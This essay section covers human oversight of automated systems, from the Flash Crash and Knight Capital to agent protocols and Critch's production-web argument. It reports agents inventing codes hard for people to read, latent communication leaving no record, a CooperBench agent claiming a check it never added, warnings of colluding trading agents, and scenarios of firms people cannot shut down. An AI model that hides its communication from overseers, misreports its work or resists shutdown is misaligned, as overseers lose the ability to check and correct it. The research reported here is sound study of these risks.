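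High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them, often to each other. This created a feedback loop. If machines pass the same 1,000 contracts back and forth ten times, they add 10,000 to the trading volume without adding a lasting buyer, and a program set to sell 9% of that volume then sells another 900.

Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. the price fell about 3%. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. Trading then became most intense as the high-frequency firms passed contracts around in what the regulators called a "hot potato" effect, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In 14 seconds, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

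According to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, the price hit its low at 2:45:28 New York time. An automatic safeguard then stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. CME Group says the pause brought buyers back by letting traders enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the price did begin to recover at that point.

No person decided on the pause, and five seconds is hardly enough time for a person to find out what has happened. The pause mostly gave other programs time to place new orders.

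The pause also covered only the futures. In the stock market, many firms' trading systems had stopped themselves, as designed, and staff had to decide whether it was safe to resume. Many firms stayed out. With real offers gone, orders traded against stub quotes, which are extreme prices that market makers post as placeholders and never expect to trade at. Some trades went through at as little as one cent between 2:45:47 and 2:47:54, all after the futures had hit their low (IFM, 2011). Shares of about 30 S&P 500 companies fell at least 10% within five minutes (Gordon, 2010, *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'*).

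The Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points before closing 348 down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades. Nasdaq cancelled only trades more than 60% away from the earlier price, so an investor who had sold at 50% below that price could not get the sale cancelled.

People had real influence that day, but nobody could have stopped the hot-potato trading by hand during the worst 14 seconds. The seller chose a program with no price limit and could have stopped it during the 20 minutes or so that it ran. Staff at trading firms chose to keep their systems off, which was sensible for each firm but left the market without buyers. Officials undid some of the damage afterwards.

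### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Two years later, people at Knight Capital had much more time but still failed to stop a runaway program. Knight was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 the firm moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused Power Peg's on-switch. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and no colleague checked the work.

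The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending staff e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had mistakenly sold another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

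Senior staff saw positions building up as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading, and at one point removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then began to run Power Peg as well.

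Speed turned Knight's small mistake into a disaster, but it does not explain why the disaster lasted 45 minutes. Staff had almost an hour and a half of warnings before the market opened. After the opening, they had time to disconnect the router but lacked the information and instructions to do so. An automatic limit would not have depended on staff having either. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed that limit in about a second.

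### Limits, halts and kill switches

Pre-trade limits block an order before it reaches the exchange if it is too large, looks like a duplicate or would take the firm over a fixed amount. People set these limits in advance, without time pressure, and a computer enforces them at the speed of trading. Since 2011 the SEC's market access rule has required American brokers to have such controls, review them regularly and have the chief executive certify them every year.

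Knight was already subject to that rule. Its compliance staff had listed the firm's controls and judged them sufficient without considering what would happen if the router failed. Its chief executive had signed a certificate with defective wording. The SEC concluded that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the episode. Rules of this kind call for human judgement at stages where there is time for it, but they don't ensure that anyone exercises it.

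A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. It suits a case like Knight's, in which one firm's system is clearly at fault and minutes matter. The firm has to decide in advance who may use it and when, because staff looking for the cause will be tempted to wait. Disconnecting a firm can also take its offers out of the market and leave it holding shares it can't sell. If many firms disconnect at once, the result could resemble the second half of the Flash Crash.

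A month after the crash, American exchanges began a trial that paused all trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes, as PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes. The pause is long enough for a person to read the news, telephone a colleague and decide whether a price makes sense. A later American rule also blocks trades outside a moving band around the recent price, so that a one-cent trade can't happen.

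Futures recovered after the pause in the Flash Crash, which is some evidence that halts work. But the worst share prices came later, which is some evidence against halting one market by itself. A halt also stops people who urgently need to sell. It can protect them from a price caused only by a malfunction, but if the price fell because of real bad news, the halt only makes them wait.

### Slowing the race

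Other reforms aim to reduce the reward for speed. One is the speed bump, a short, deliberate delay. The American exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds, which gives its own computers time to update the prices of certain standing orders before a faster trader can trade against them at outdated prices. A delay that applied equally to everything, including cancellations, would change nothing, because a program that was 10 microseconds ahead would still be 10 microseconds ahead. Mary could not react within 350 microseconds, so she would benefit only if the exchange updated her price for her.

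Budish, Cramton and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), propose a larger change, which they call frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, instead of processing them one at a time. It would then hold an auction in which all trades take place at the same price.

Suppose two programs in the earlier example detect the news and both try to buy Mary's 1,000 shares. Arriving first doesn't secure the shares, so the programs have to outbid each other, and the price rises to about $100.10. Mary sells at that price and loses almost nothing, even though she didn't cancel her offer in time. Competition between the fast traders protects her, so if only one program detected the news, it could still buy at about $100.01.

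This matters because a tenth of a second is still too short for Mary to react. *Libra* (2019) gives a formula for how much of a speed advantage survives when two traders who land in the same batch have an equal chance of winning. If a batch lasts L and one trader is slower by d, the slower trader wins with probability

½ × (L − d) / L

as long as d is no larger than L. A value of 50% would mean that speed no longer mattered. *Libra* applies the formula to batches of 2 and 3 milliseconds and a trader who is 1 millisecond slower. The table extends it to longer batches and to a person who reacts a quarter of a second after the machine.

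| Batch length | Chance for a machine 1 millisecond slower | Chance for a person 250 milliseconds slower |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 25% | 0% |
| 3 milliseconds | 33% | 0% |
| 10 milliseconds | 45% | 0% |
| 100 milliseconds | 49.5% | 0% |
| 1 second | about 50% | 37.5% |

*Libra* is right that very short batches leave the faster trader with an advantage, but almost none of that advantage remains between machines at a tenth of a second, the length Budish and colleagues suggest. The formula also leaves out competition on price, which reduces what the faster trader can win. The table shows that batches long enough to end the race between machines would still be far too short for a person to join it. They could, however, make it safer for a person to leave an offer standing.

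The evidence on how markets would work under such a system is mixed. *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025) cites simulations in which latency arbitrage widened spreads, and a study of Euronext data that concluded auctions often do better than continuous trading. In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues also argued that batches would make small flash crashes less likely, because more shares would be on offer near the current price. They predicted this from their analysis and had not observed it.

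The main objection to batch trading is that people want to trade when they choose. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) concludes that neither batch nor continuous trading is best on every measure, and that neither would benefit every group. A wait of a tenth of a second would hardly matter to a pension fund, but it could matter to a firm that has to trade in two linked markets at once, especially if only one of them uses batches.

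Many exchanges already open and close the day with an auction, and *AHEAD* (2020) notes that some hold auctions throughout the day. But major exchanges had not replaced continuous trading with frequent batch auctions by the time of *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), almost a decade after the proposal. Exchanges sell fast connections and data to the firms competing on speed, so they have little reason to end that competition themselves.

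### Trading agents that learn

The programs in the Flash Crash and at Knight followed fixed instructions. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that more autonomous AI models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. It also said such models could collude without their managers intending or noticing it.

A pre-trade limit would work on a learning agent much as it would have on Knight's router, because it checks an order regardless of why it was placed. It would be less effective if agents at many firms had all learned to sell at the same moment, each within its own limit. Only a market-wide control, such as a trading halt, would then give people time to find out why the agents were selling.

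## How language-model agents talk, trade and choose among themselves

Trading programs send orders with fixed fields, such as a price and a quantity. Agents that run on language models can send each other ordinary sentences, which a person can read and answer, so people should find it easier to take part than on a stock exchange. But ordinary sentences take machines more time and computation to produce than fixed fields do, and operators don't have to make their agents use them or consult a person.

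### One task under the Agent2Agent standard

Agent2Agent, or A2A, is an open standard for handing work from one agent to another, including agents built by different companies. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that makes identity tools for agents, uses the example of an engineer on call when an online checkout slows down. Under A2A's rules, the repair could go like this:

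1. The engineer tells an orchestrator, an agent that hands out work to others, to find the cause and fix it if that is safe.
2. The orchestrator looks for a specialist agent and downloads its agent card. This is a file at a standard web address that lists the agent's skills, how to reach it and which credentials it accepts.
3. The orchestrator sends the specialist a message describing the work. The specialist opens a task, gives it an ID and reports its state as "working".
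4. The specialist finds that the payments service needs a restart, which it has no authority to carry out. It changes the task's state to "authorization required" and stops.
5. The orchestrator lacks that authority too, so it puts its own task into the same state, and the request reaches the engineer.
6. The engineer approves. The specialist restarts the service, sends back a report and marks the task as completed.

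The engineer doesn't help choose the specialist or word the request. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) presents this as a benefit, since agents can read each other's cards and delegate tasks "without manual intervention".

A task can also pause because the agent needs more information. In an example from the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a client asks for a flight, and the booking agent pauses the task to ask for the origin and destination. The client may be a person's app or another agent whose instructions already contain the answer. According to AG2's *Advanced*, the AG2 framework handles such a pause by calling a function on the client's side. The sample function waits for a person to type a reply, but a developer could write one that replies automatically.

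The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol suits slow human replies better than a stock exchange does. Its designers expected some tasks to take a long time, and an agent can notify the client when a task changes state. An engineer who takes an hour to answer a repair request delays the repair by an hour but can still decide whether it happens.

### Who governs A2A and who must approve

A2A is an industry standard rather than a regulator's rule. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, that June. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) dates the first stable version to March 2026 and its move to the Agentic AI Foundation to August. That foundation, which the Linux Foundation directs, also looks after the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. It had 305 member organisations in October, including technology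 companies, a large bank and research institutions (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

More than 150 organisations back A2A, and the project behind it reports that companies use it in supply chains and financial services. Actual use may be lower than this suggests. Rijo (2026) reports in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that only five of 22 AI firms use it. In September, Dougherty (2026), a developer who likes the standard, wrote in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* that usage was still low and that even the most advanced multi-agent work took place on a single machine.

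The specification is meant to support interactions that "may involve" a person, but each operator decides which actions need human approval. If an operator requires none, a task can go from agent card to finished result without pausing for a person to approve it.

Even when a person approves something, A2A does not define what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. The protocol bars an agent from treating the pause as permission, or from assuming that a credential it receives also covers later messages about the same task. The rest depends on the software, so the engineer's "yes" might allow one restart, or any number of restarts until midnight.

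The engineer may also know little about what they are approving. A2A does not require agents to reveal their plans, memory or tools to each other. A request has no standard field naming the skill it calls on, so the receiving agent has to infer the skill from the text. AGNTCY points out that a program checking requests between two agents therefore has no named operation to compare with a list of permitted ones. AGNTCY's own software can send an alert to a person's device naming the calling agent, the receiving agent and the tool. AGNTCY proposes combining these alerts with A2A's pauses so that the person sees the original goal and the specific action, but parts of that design do not exist yet.

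People also behave in ways that a simple pause cannot represent. *Agent-Human Interaction* (2026), a discussion draft for a possible internet standard, lists some of them: a person may reply late, reply twice, correct an earlier answer, pass the decision to a colleague or become unreachable. According to the draft, recording all this as a single call or task state obscures who was responsible. An operator who wants people to keep real influence over decisions therefore has to build much of the system for it, while systems for agents to deal with each other are available ready-made.

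### From sentences to internal states

An operator can save money by having agents stop using full sentences. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, propose a way to do this called Agora. Two agents start in natural language. If they keep exchanging the same kind of request, such as for a weather forecast for a given place and date, they agree on a format and record it in a plain-language protocol document. Each agent's language model then writes a short program, called a routine, that produces or reads messages in that format. The routines then handle those requests without running a language model. The agents return to natural language for unusual requests or when a routine fails.

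Marro and colleagues tested the Agora communication protocol on a network of 100 agents. Running the network cost $36.23 when the agents used only natural language and $7.67 with Agora, a saving of nearly 80%.

A person can still read the protocol document and use it to decode the messages, but the messages no longer carry context. A sentence asking for Saturday's forecast might mention that it is for an outdoor wedding, while the routine sends only a place and a date. A language model also no longer reads each message, so a strange request that fits the format may go through unless someone has written a check for it.

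*When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) describes compact notations that language models use for reasoning. The notations evolve through a process that rewards correct answers per token, a token being a word or part of a word. Successful notations drop most of the explanation and keep variable names, markers for subgoals and short operators. A symbol survives because it helps the models reason reliably, "not because it is intrinsically meaningful to humans". The notations still borrow from mathematics and ordinary abbreviations, so a patient reader could probably follow some of them, but would have to work out why one step leads to the next.

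The most radical way for agents to save time and tokens is to communicate without words. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, works on those, and converts the result into a word only at the end of each step. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets agents pass these internal numbers directly to one another. Compared with other methods, including agents that exchanged text, it was up to 14.6% more accurate, produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens and ran about four times as fast. Only the final answer is in words, so if it is wrong, people have no conversation between the agents to search for the mistake.

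This method requires access to each model's internals, and the models have to represent information in compatible ways. Companies that connect their agents through A2A normally hide those internals from each other, so they can't easily use the method between companies. It is more practical when one operator runs all the agents, which Dougherty says is how most advanced multi-agent work is still done. That operator can give up the written record without asking anyone, and may decide that a fourfold gain in speed is worth losing it if nobody was reading it.

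### Slang among agents

Agents can also drift away from readable language without an engineer designing a new code for them. *GlossoGen* (2026) tested when this happens by giving teams of agents a shared task and a time budget for messages of either 2,000 or 150 seconds. Some teams also had a "postmortem" stage to discuss how things had gone. The experiment included 120 runs across three models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

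Teams with the generous budget didn't need to depart from English and mostly kept to it. On the tight budget, teams without a postmortem generally failed, and even teams with one failed in most runs. The teams that succeeded had developed a systematic code that went beyond abbreviation. The researchers argue that most people would struggle to decode it without a lot of time and context.

These codes arose among models that were already trained, when messages were scarce and the agents could confer, whereas the private codes in Hanabi came from self-play. Operators have some control over this because they set the message limit. But a tight limit is also the obvious way to save money, although the agents' low success rate suggests that it is not yet a reliable one.

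People often invent shorthand with each other, and *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) tested whether they can share it with agents. The test used tangrams, abstract figures made from simple shapes. One player describes a figure, and the other has to pick it out. Two people who play repeatedly might start with "the one that looks like a person kneeling to the left" and end up with "kneeler".

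Over repeated rounds, pairs of people and pairs of language models both developed shorter, more consistent descriptions and became more accurate, but mixed pairs did not. The researchers then prompted the models to write more like people, which made their messages about as short as human ones. Mixed pairs still had fewer words in common and were less accurate than either kind of matched pair, so message length alone did not explain their difficulty.

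This is one of the few comparisons of people-only, machine-only and mixed pairs on the same task, and the mixed pairs did worst. Earlier findings are less consistent. One study the paper cites found that neither pairs of models nor mixed pairs developed conventions, and that pairs of models became less accurate over time. Another found that models developed conventions with human listeners after researchers trained them for both success and brevity. Training can evidently close some of the gap, as it did in Hanabi.

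### Do agents work better without people?

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two coding agents work together as well as some warnings about AI coordination suggest. It used 652 programming tasks based on real open-source projects. Each task required two new, compatible features that usually touched the same parts of the code. Two agents each built one feature, working on separate copies of the project and sending each other messages. The researchers then merged the copies and tested both features. For comparison, a single agent built both.

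Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only about 25% of tasks when working in pairs, roughly half the rate of a single agent doing all the work. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but being able to communicate made no significant difference to their success. It did help them avoid editing the same lines. When an agent's opening message included a plan, 29.4% of pairs had conflicting edits, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But two agents can agree on who edits which lines and still write code that doesn't work together. One pair divided up the lines successfully but never discussed which values their code should use.

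Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had been told about its partner's work but carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. For example, one agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the merged code did not contain the check. Its partner couldn't verify the report because it couldn't see that agent's copy of the project. The remaining 26% were communication breakdowns, such as unanswered questions.

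These results count against the idea that current machines coordinate easily with each other, though both leading models in the study are now more than a year old. They do not show that adding a person would help, because Khatua and colleagues did not test any human or mixed teams on these tasks. They say only that human teams, unlike their agents, usually gain from extra members. An operator who read the study might reasonably replace two agents with one, which would still leave people out.

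The penalty also depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that agent teams with a central coordinator did about 80% better than a single agent on a financial analysis task that was easy to divide. On tasks where each step depended on the one before, every type of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. CooperBench includes tasks designed to have parts that interfere with each other, so its results probably show agent teams close to their worst.

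Even small design choices can reduce cooperation among agents. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from several model families into games that required a joint decision. In one game, the group had to elect a leader with at least three-quarters of the votes. There was no reward for favouring any family. When the agents could see which family each of them belonged to, they split into factions by family. On average they needed 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

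Del Giudice and colleagues found that the agents split into factions because of their model-family labels, rather than any real difference between the models. When the researchers shuffled the family names, the factions followed the false names, and arbitrary colours had the same effect. They recommend hiding these labels from the agents while the operator keeps a record of them. The models were fairly small, and none of the groups included a person. An obvious next experiment is to test whether agents would also form a faction against a participant labelled "human".

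*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with either a person or a bot. The researchers told some players the truth about their partner and misled others. Bots got more cooperation from their partners than people did, but only while the partners did not know they were playing with a bot. Some of the shortfall in mixed human-machine teams may therefore come from people's attitude to machines, which better software would not necessarily change.

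In other work, involving a person improves the result. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2025) compared agents that worked alone with agents that could consult their user along the way. Real users preferred the joint result in 86% of comparisons for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for literature reviews. They had helped make the joint result, which may have biased them in its favor. But they also knew things the agent didn't, such as how early they were willing to get up for a flight.

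The earlier evidence that people hold back a stronger model came mostly from tasks with a fixed right answer. When the goal is to suit a particular person, that person has information the other participants lack. An operator could collect some of it in advance with a questionnaire, but people often discover what they want only when they see a draft.

Agents can also coordinate at scale without human direction. Del Giudice and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the evaluation group METR on about 1,200 independently launched agents. Roughly 700 of them organised themselves on a shared message board, with roles and task assignments that no person had designed. The incident does not show that they did better work as a result.

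### When agents choose what to buy and read

People can lose influence even if they never work alongside an agent. When an assistant picks a product, a supplier or a job applicant for its user, sellers and applicants depend on the assistant's preferences. If it favours machine-written text, people who write their own are at a disadvantage, though no one decided to exclude them.

In *AI–AI Bias*, published in *PNAS*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether several language models favored items with machine-written descriptions. They had a model write its own versions of human-written descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. In separate prompts, they asked a model to choose between two items, one with a human-written description and one with a machine-written description. The models tended to choose the item with the machine-written description.

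Machine-written descriptions might be better, so the researchers also asked 13 people to choose. For products, people picked the item GPT-4 had described little more than a third of the time, while GPT-4 itself picked it nearly nine times in ten. For papers and films, people also leaned towards the machine-written text, though less strongly than GPT-4 did. Quality may therefore explain part of GPT-4's preference for papers and films, but it probably doesn't explain the result for products. Thirteen people is a small sample, and the models are several generations old.

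The obvious response for a seller is to let a language model write the description. Laurito and colleagues call the likely result a "gate tax", because people would have to pay for a good model just to be considered. Sellers who pay can stay in the market, but customers no longer read what they wrote themselves. Alice, the blogger in ARCHES who handed over the writing of her headlines and then her posts, was in a similar position with a search engine.

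In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues built a simulated market in which customers' agents searched for businesses, and the businesses' agents replied with offers. The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers when search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the number of options grew. All the models were severely biased towards the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

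If two businesses make equally good offers and the first to arrive is 10 times as likely to win, the slower one gets one sale in 11, or about 9%. If the first is 30 times as likely to win, the slower one gets about 3%. A plumber who answers enquiries in the evening would hardly ever beat an agent that answers in a second, however good the plumber's work or price. The simulation had no human sellers, but the bias works against any slower seller, whether a person or an agent.

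This race would be easy to stop, unlike the races on stock exchanges. A customer's agent could collect offers until a deadline, shuffle them and only then compare them. This resembles the batch auctions that Budish and colleagues proposed, but each batch can stay open long enough for people to take part. Someone who wants a bathroom repaired next week can wait until tomorrow for offers, which gives plumbers time to reply. Waiting that long wouldn't work for someone ordering lunch. The customer also has to want a better offer enough to wait, and the company that makes the agent has to build in the delay.

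### Moltbook, where people could only watch

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, reserved posting for agents, while people were "welcome to observe". Some posts seemed to show agents founding a religion, complaining about their owners and proposing a private language. These posts spread widely within days of the site's opening, and many readers took them as evidence of what agents do when people are not involved.

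People were more involved in Moltbook than its rules suggested. In *Hacking Moltbook* (2026), the security firm Wiz found a database open to outsiders. It listed about 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person with a simple script. Until Moltbook fixed the fault, outsiders could also change other accounts' posts.

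Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate whether a person had prompted them. Most agents on Moltbook ran on a program called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals to read and post. If the owner tells the agent to post in between, the timing becomes irregular. Li traced six of the phenomena that attracted the most attention, and none started with a clearly autonomous agent. Three came from accounts with the irregular timing typical of human prompting, one came from an account with a mixed pattern, and two came from accounts with too few posts to classify.

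Moltbook's rules excluded people from the conversation, but people still shaped its best-known parts. Li's method may miss some of the owners' influence, because an owner can write an agent's personality and opinions into its instructions and then leave it to post on schedule.

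## How competition turns a performance gap into the removal of people

When a plumber loses work to an agent that replies in a second, other plumbers have a reason to get an agent too. The argument that this kind of pressure could remove people from much of the economy has four premises:

1. Machine-only systems do better than mixed systems on whatever the market rewards.
2. Rival firms can adopt machine-only systems.
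3. Firms that keep people lose customers or investment to firms that don't.
4. No firm can stop this by holding back alone.

If all four conditions hold, firms will remove people even if every firm would rather keep them. But each condition can fail. Machines far outperform people at trading that takes microseconds, yet travellers preferred plans from agents that consulted them. A law that reserves a decision for a person keeps rivals from automating it. Customers who can wait until tomorrow have little reason to leave a slower firm. Whether a firm can keep people and still compete depends on what its rivals do, which is easier to see with numbers.

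### Two firms and their payoffs

Suppose firms A and B share a market worth 20 units of profit. If both keep people in their systems, or both remove them, each earns 10. If only one removes them, that firm earns 15 because its agents no longer wait for approvals, and its rival earns 5. Unchecked agents also do 8 units of harm per firm. The firm bears 2 of these itself, in repairs and lost goodwill, and outsiders bear the other 6. The table gives A's profit and then B's.

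| | B keeps people | B removes people |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people** | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| **A removes people** | 13, 5 | 8, 8 |

Whatever B does, A earns 3 more by removing people. B is in the same position, so both firms remove people and each earns 8, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept them. Outsiders bear 12 units of harm. The firms are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and their managers may regret the result.

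A shared rule or liability for harm changes A's best choice. In the next table, the rule requires both firms to keep people, and a firm that breaks it faces an expected fine of 4. Under full liability, a firm pays for all 8 units of harm its agents cause.

| Choices | A's profit with no rule | With the shared rule | With full liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep people | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only A removes them | 13 | 9 | 7 |
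| Only B removes them | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both remove them | 8 | 4 | 2 |

With either measure, A now does better by keeping people, whatever B does. The expected fine has to exceed 3, so if inspectors catch half of violations, the fine itself has to exceed 6. The rule also has to apply to both firms. If B operates in a country without it, A obeys and earns 5 while B earns 13.

Liability doesn't require a regulator to decide where people are needed, but someone has to trace the harm. In this example, removing people stays profitable unless outsiders recover more than half of their losses. They might not recover that much if the harm is spread thinly over many people or if nobody can tell whose agent caused it.

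The firms might also keep people without any law if they expect to compete for many years. Suppose each firm keeps people as long as the other does, and removes them permanently once the other removes them. A firm that removes people first earns 13 in the first year and 8 in every later year, instead of 10 every year. Keeping people is worthwhile if the firm values next year's profit at least 60% as much as this year's. Two established companies might manage this, but new entrants could disrupt the arrangement. Neither firm can easily check whether the other's human approvals are genuine, and competition authorities may object to rivals agreeing to work more slowly.

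This assumes that the firms regret the outcome. If each firm also saved 3 units in wages by removing people, it would earn 11 without them. The firms would then have no reason to want a rule, so any pressure for one would have to come from the workers and outsiders who lose.

### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells a story in which this competition spreads through an economy. Technology companies sell assistants that recommend more profitable business decisions, and managers find that the assistants can do most of their jobs. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and those in materials, property, construction and utilities begin trading mainly with each other. With the help of robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that can run without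 input from any company outside it. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

Banks run by people are now too slow for the web, so its companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Because the goods are cheap, nobody can easily prove in court that the companies harm consumers. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing the wrong goals, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then use up or destroy things that people need to survive but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

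Critch's main claim is that the story ends the same way no matter who takes which step. In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, some banks automate and keep up with the web, and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract more of the companies and grow faster, until stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even though different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will rejoin the others. In his story, competitive pressure keeps the economy on course in the same way. Shutting down or correcting one company would not be enough, so he also wants to reduce the pressure.

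The payoff table supports part of this claim, since both firms end up without people whichever moves first. But Critch wrote all three versions of the story, so the fact that they end the same way illustrates his idea but doesn't test it. He also notes that competition works differently across industries, and that companies have sometimes competed to improve safety. The ending depends on every government failing to act in time, which is a much stronger assumption than that companies want to save money.

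### Would an automated firm still serve its owners?

In the comments on Critch's post, Paul Christiano argued that automation was not the problem. An aligned firm, meaning one whose AI systems do what its owners want, would also be fully automated, trade in the same network and produce just as efficiently. He thought a firm could start using its resources against its shareholders' interests only if its individual AI systems were misaligned, in which case the remedy was to align them.

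Critch gave the example of an automated chief executive that at first checks in regularly with its board. The board decides that these meetings slow the company down and tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Other companies' boards do the same, and each wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree on a halt. The company drifts away from what its owners want even though the system has followed its instructions.

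Critch also treated alignment as a matter of degree. If each decision preserves 99.99% of the fit between a company's actions and its owners' wishes, and the losses compound, about 90% of the fit remains after 1,000 decisions but only 37% after 10,000. Someone could correct the losses before they build up, but companies that drop the check-ins lose the step meant for doing that.

Christiano did not accept the executive as an example of alignment. He saw a system that keeps its board happy from day to day, while moving further from what the board really wants, as a textbook case of misalignment. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "alignment" means and partly about how much it costs a firm to look after people.

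Christiano thought a group could spend generously on human welfare and lose ground only slowly to competitors that reinvest more. He estimated that if everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and one group reinvests 95%, that group's share of the world's wealth will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. In a simple model where wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, the loss is smaller, about 31%.

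But a firm loses much less by paying people than by waiting for them. In the earlier example of an agent working through half-second steps, dropping three human approvals made the work 37 times faster, a far greater advantage than a few percentage points of reinvestment. Christiano's reply is therefore a good reason to expect aligned firms to keep their owners rich, but a weaker reason to expect the owners to keep making decisions. The owners could benefit without taking part, like the passenger in a driverless car. People who own no shares would need taxes or some other transfer to benefit.

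Christiano also asked why the automated parts of rival companies would cooperate with each other better than their owners do. If an American manufacturer's software gave the company's know-how to a Chinese rival for free, the manufacturer would lose to one that charged for it. Critch replied that faster and more creative negotiators could find deals that benefit both sides, such as two monopolies charging each other less. He worried that the parts of each company best at such deals would also be the least attached to human interests. They did not settle the point, but Critch's story doesn't depend on it, because competition on speed alone is enough to make the boards in it give up their meetings.

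Another commenter, Carl Shulman, questioned the claim that nobody could hold back. He argued that a handful of governments have the power to force a slowdown, and that aligned AI advisers would warn them that their own survival was at stake. He compared the likely response to the avoidance of nuclear war, but accepted that the situation could change if small firms or countries came to match the great powers. Critch's personal judgement was that there is at least a 10% chance of a race to the bottom between cultures that ends in human extinction this century. Shulman's point weakens the argument, because governments can impose a shared rule, which a single firm cannot do.

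### If institutions no longer need people

A government can play that role only if it still acts for its citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because they need them. David Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch, co-wrote the paper.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions serving their interests. People do this deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do it unintentionally, through their work and spending. Workers receive about 60% of US national output and spend much of it as consumers, so companies have to make things people want. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' labour likewise has a reason to look after them and give them a say. That reason would weaken if the state were funded mainly by taxes on AI companies. Deliberate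 pressure would weaken too, since a strike achieves little against an employer that can run without the strikers.

Competition starts the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that maintain strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, perhaps enough to put them out of business. Firms and workers would also invest less in skills that machines might soon replace, which would speed up the replacement. People might remain comfortable on dividends or a basic income while the economy became less and less responsive to them. In the worst case, AI companies would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford basic goods.

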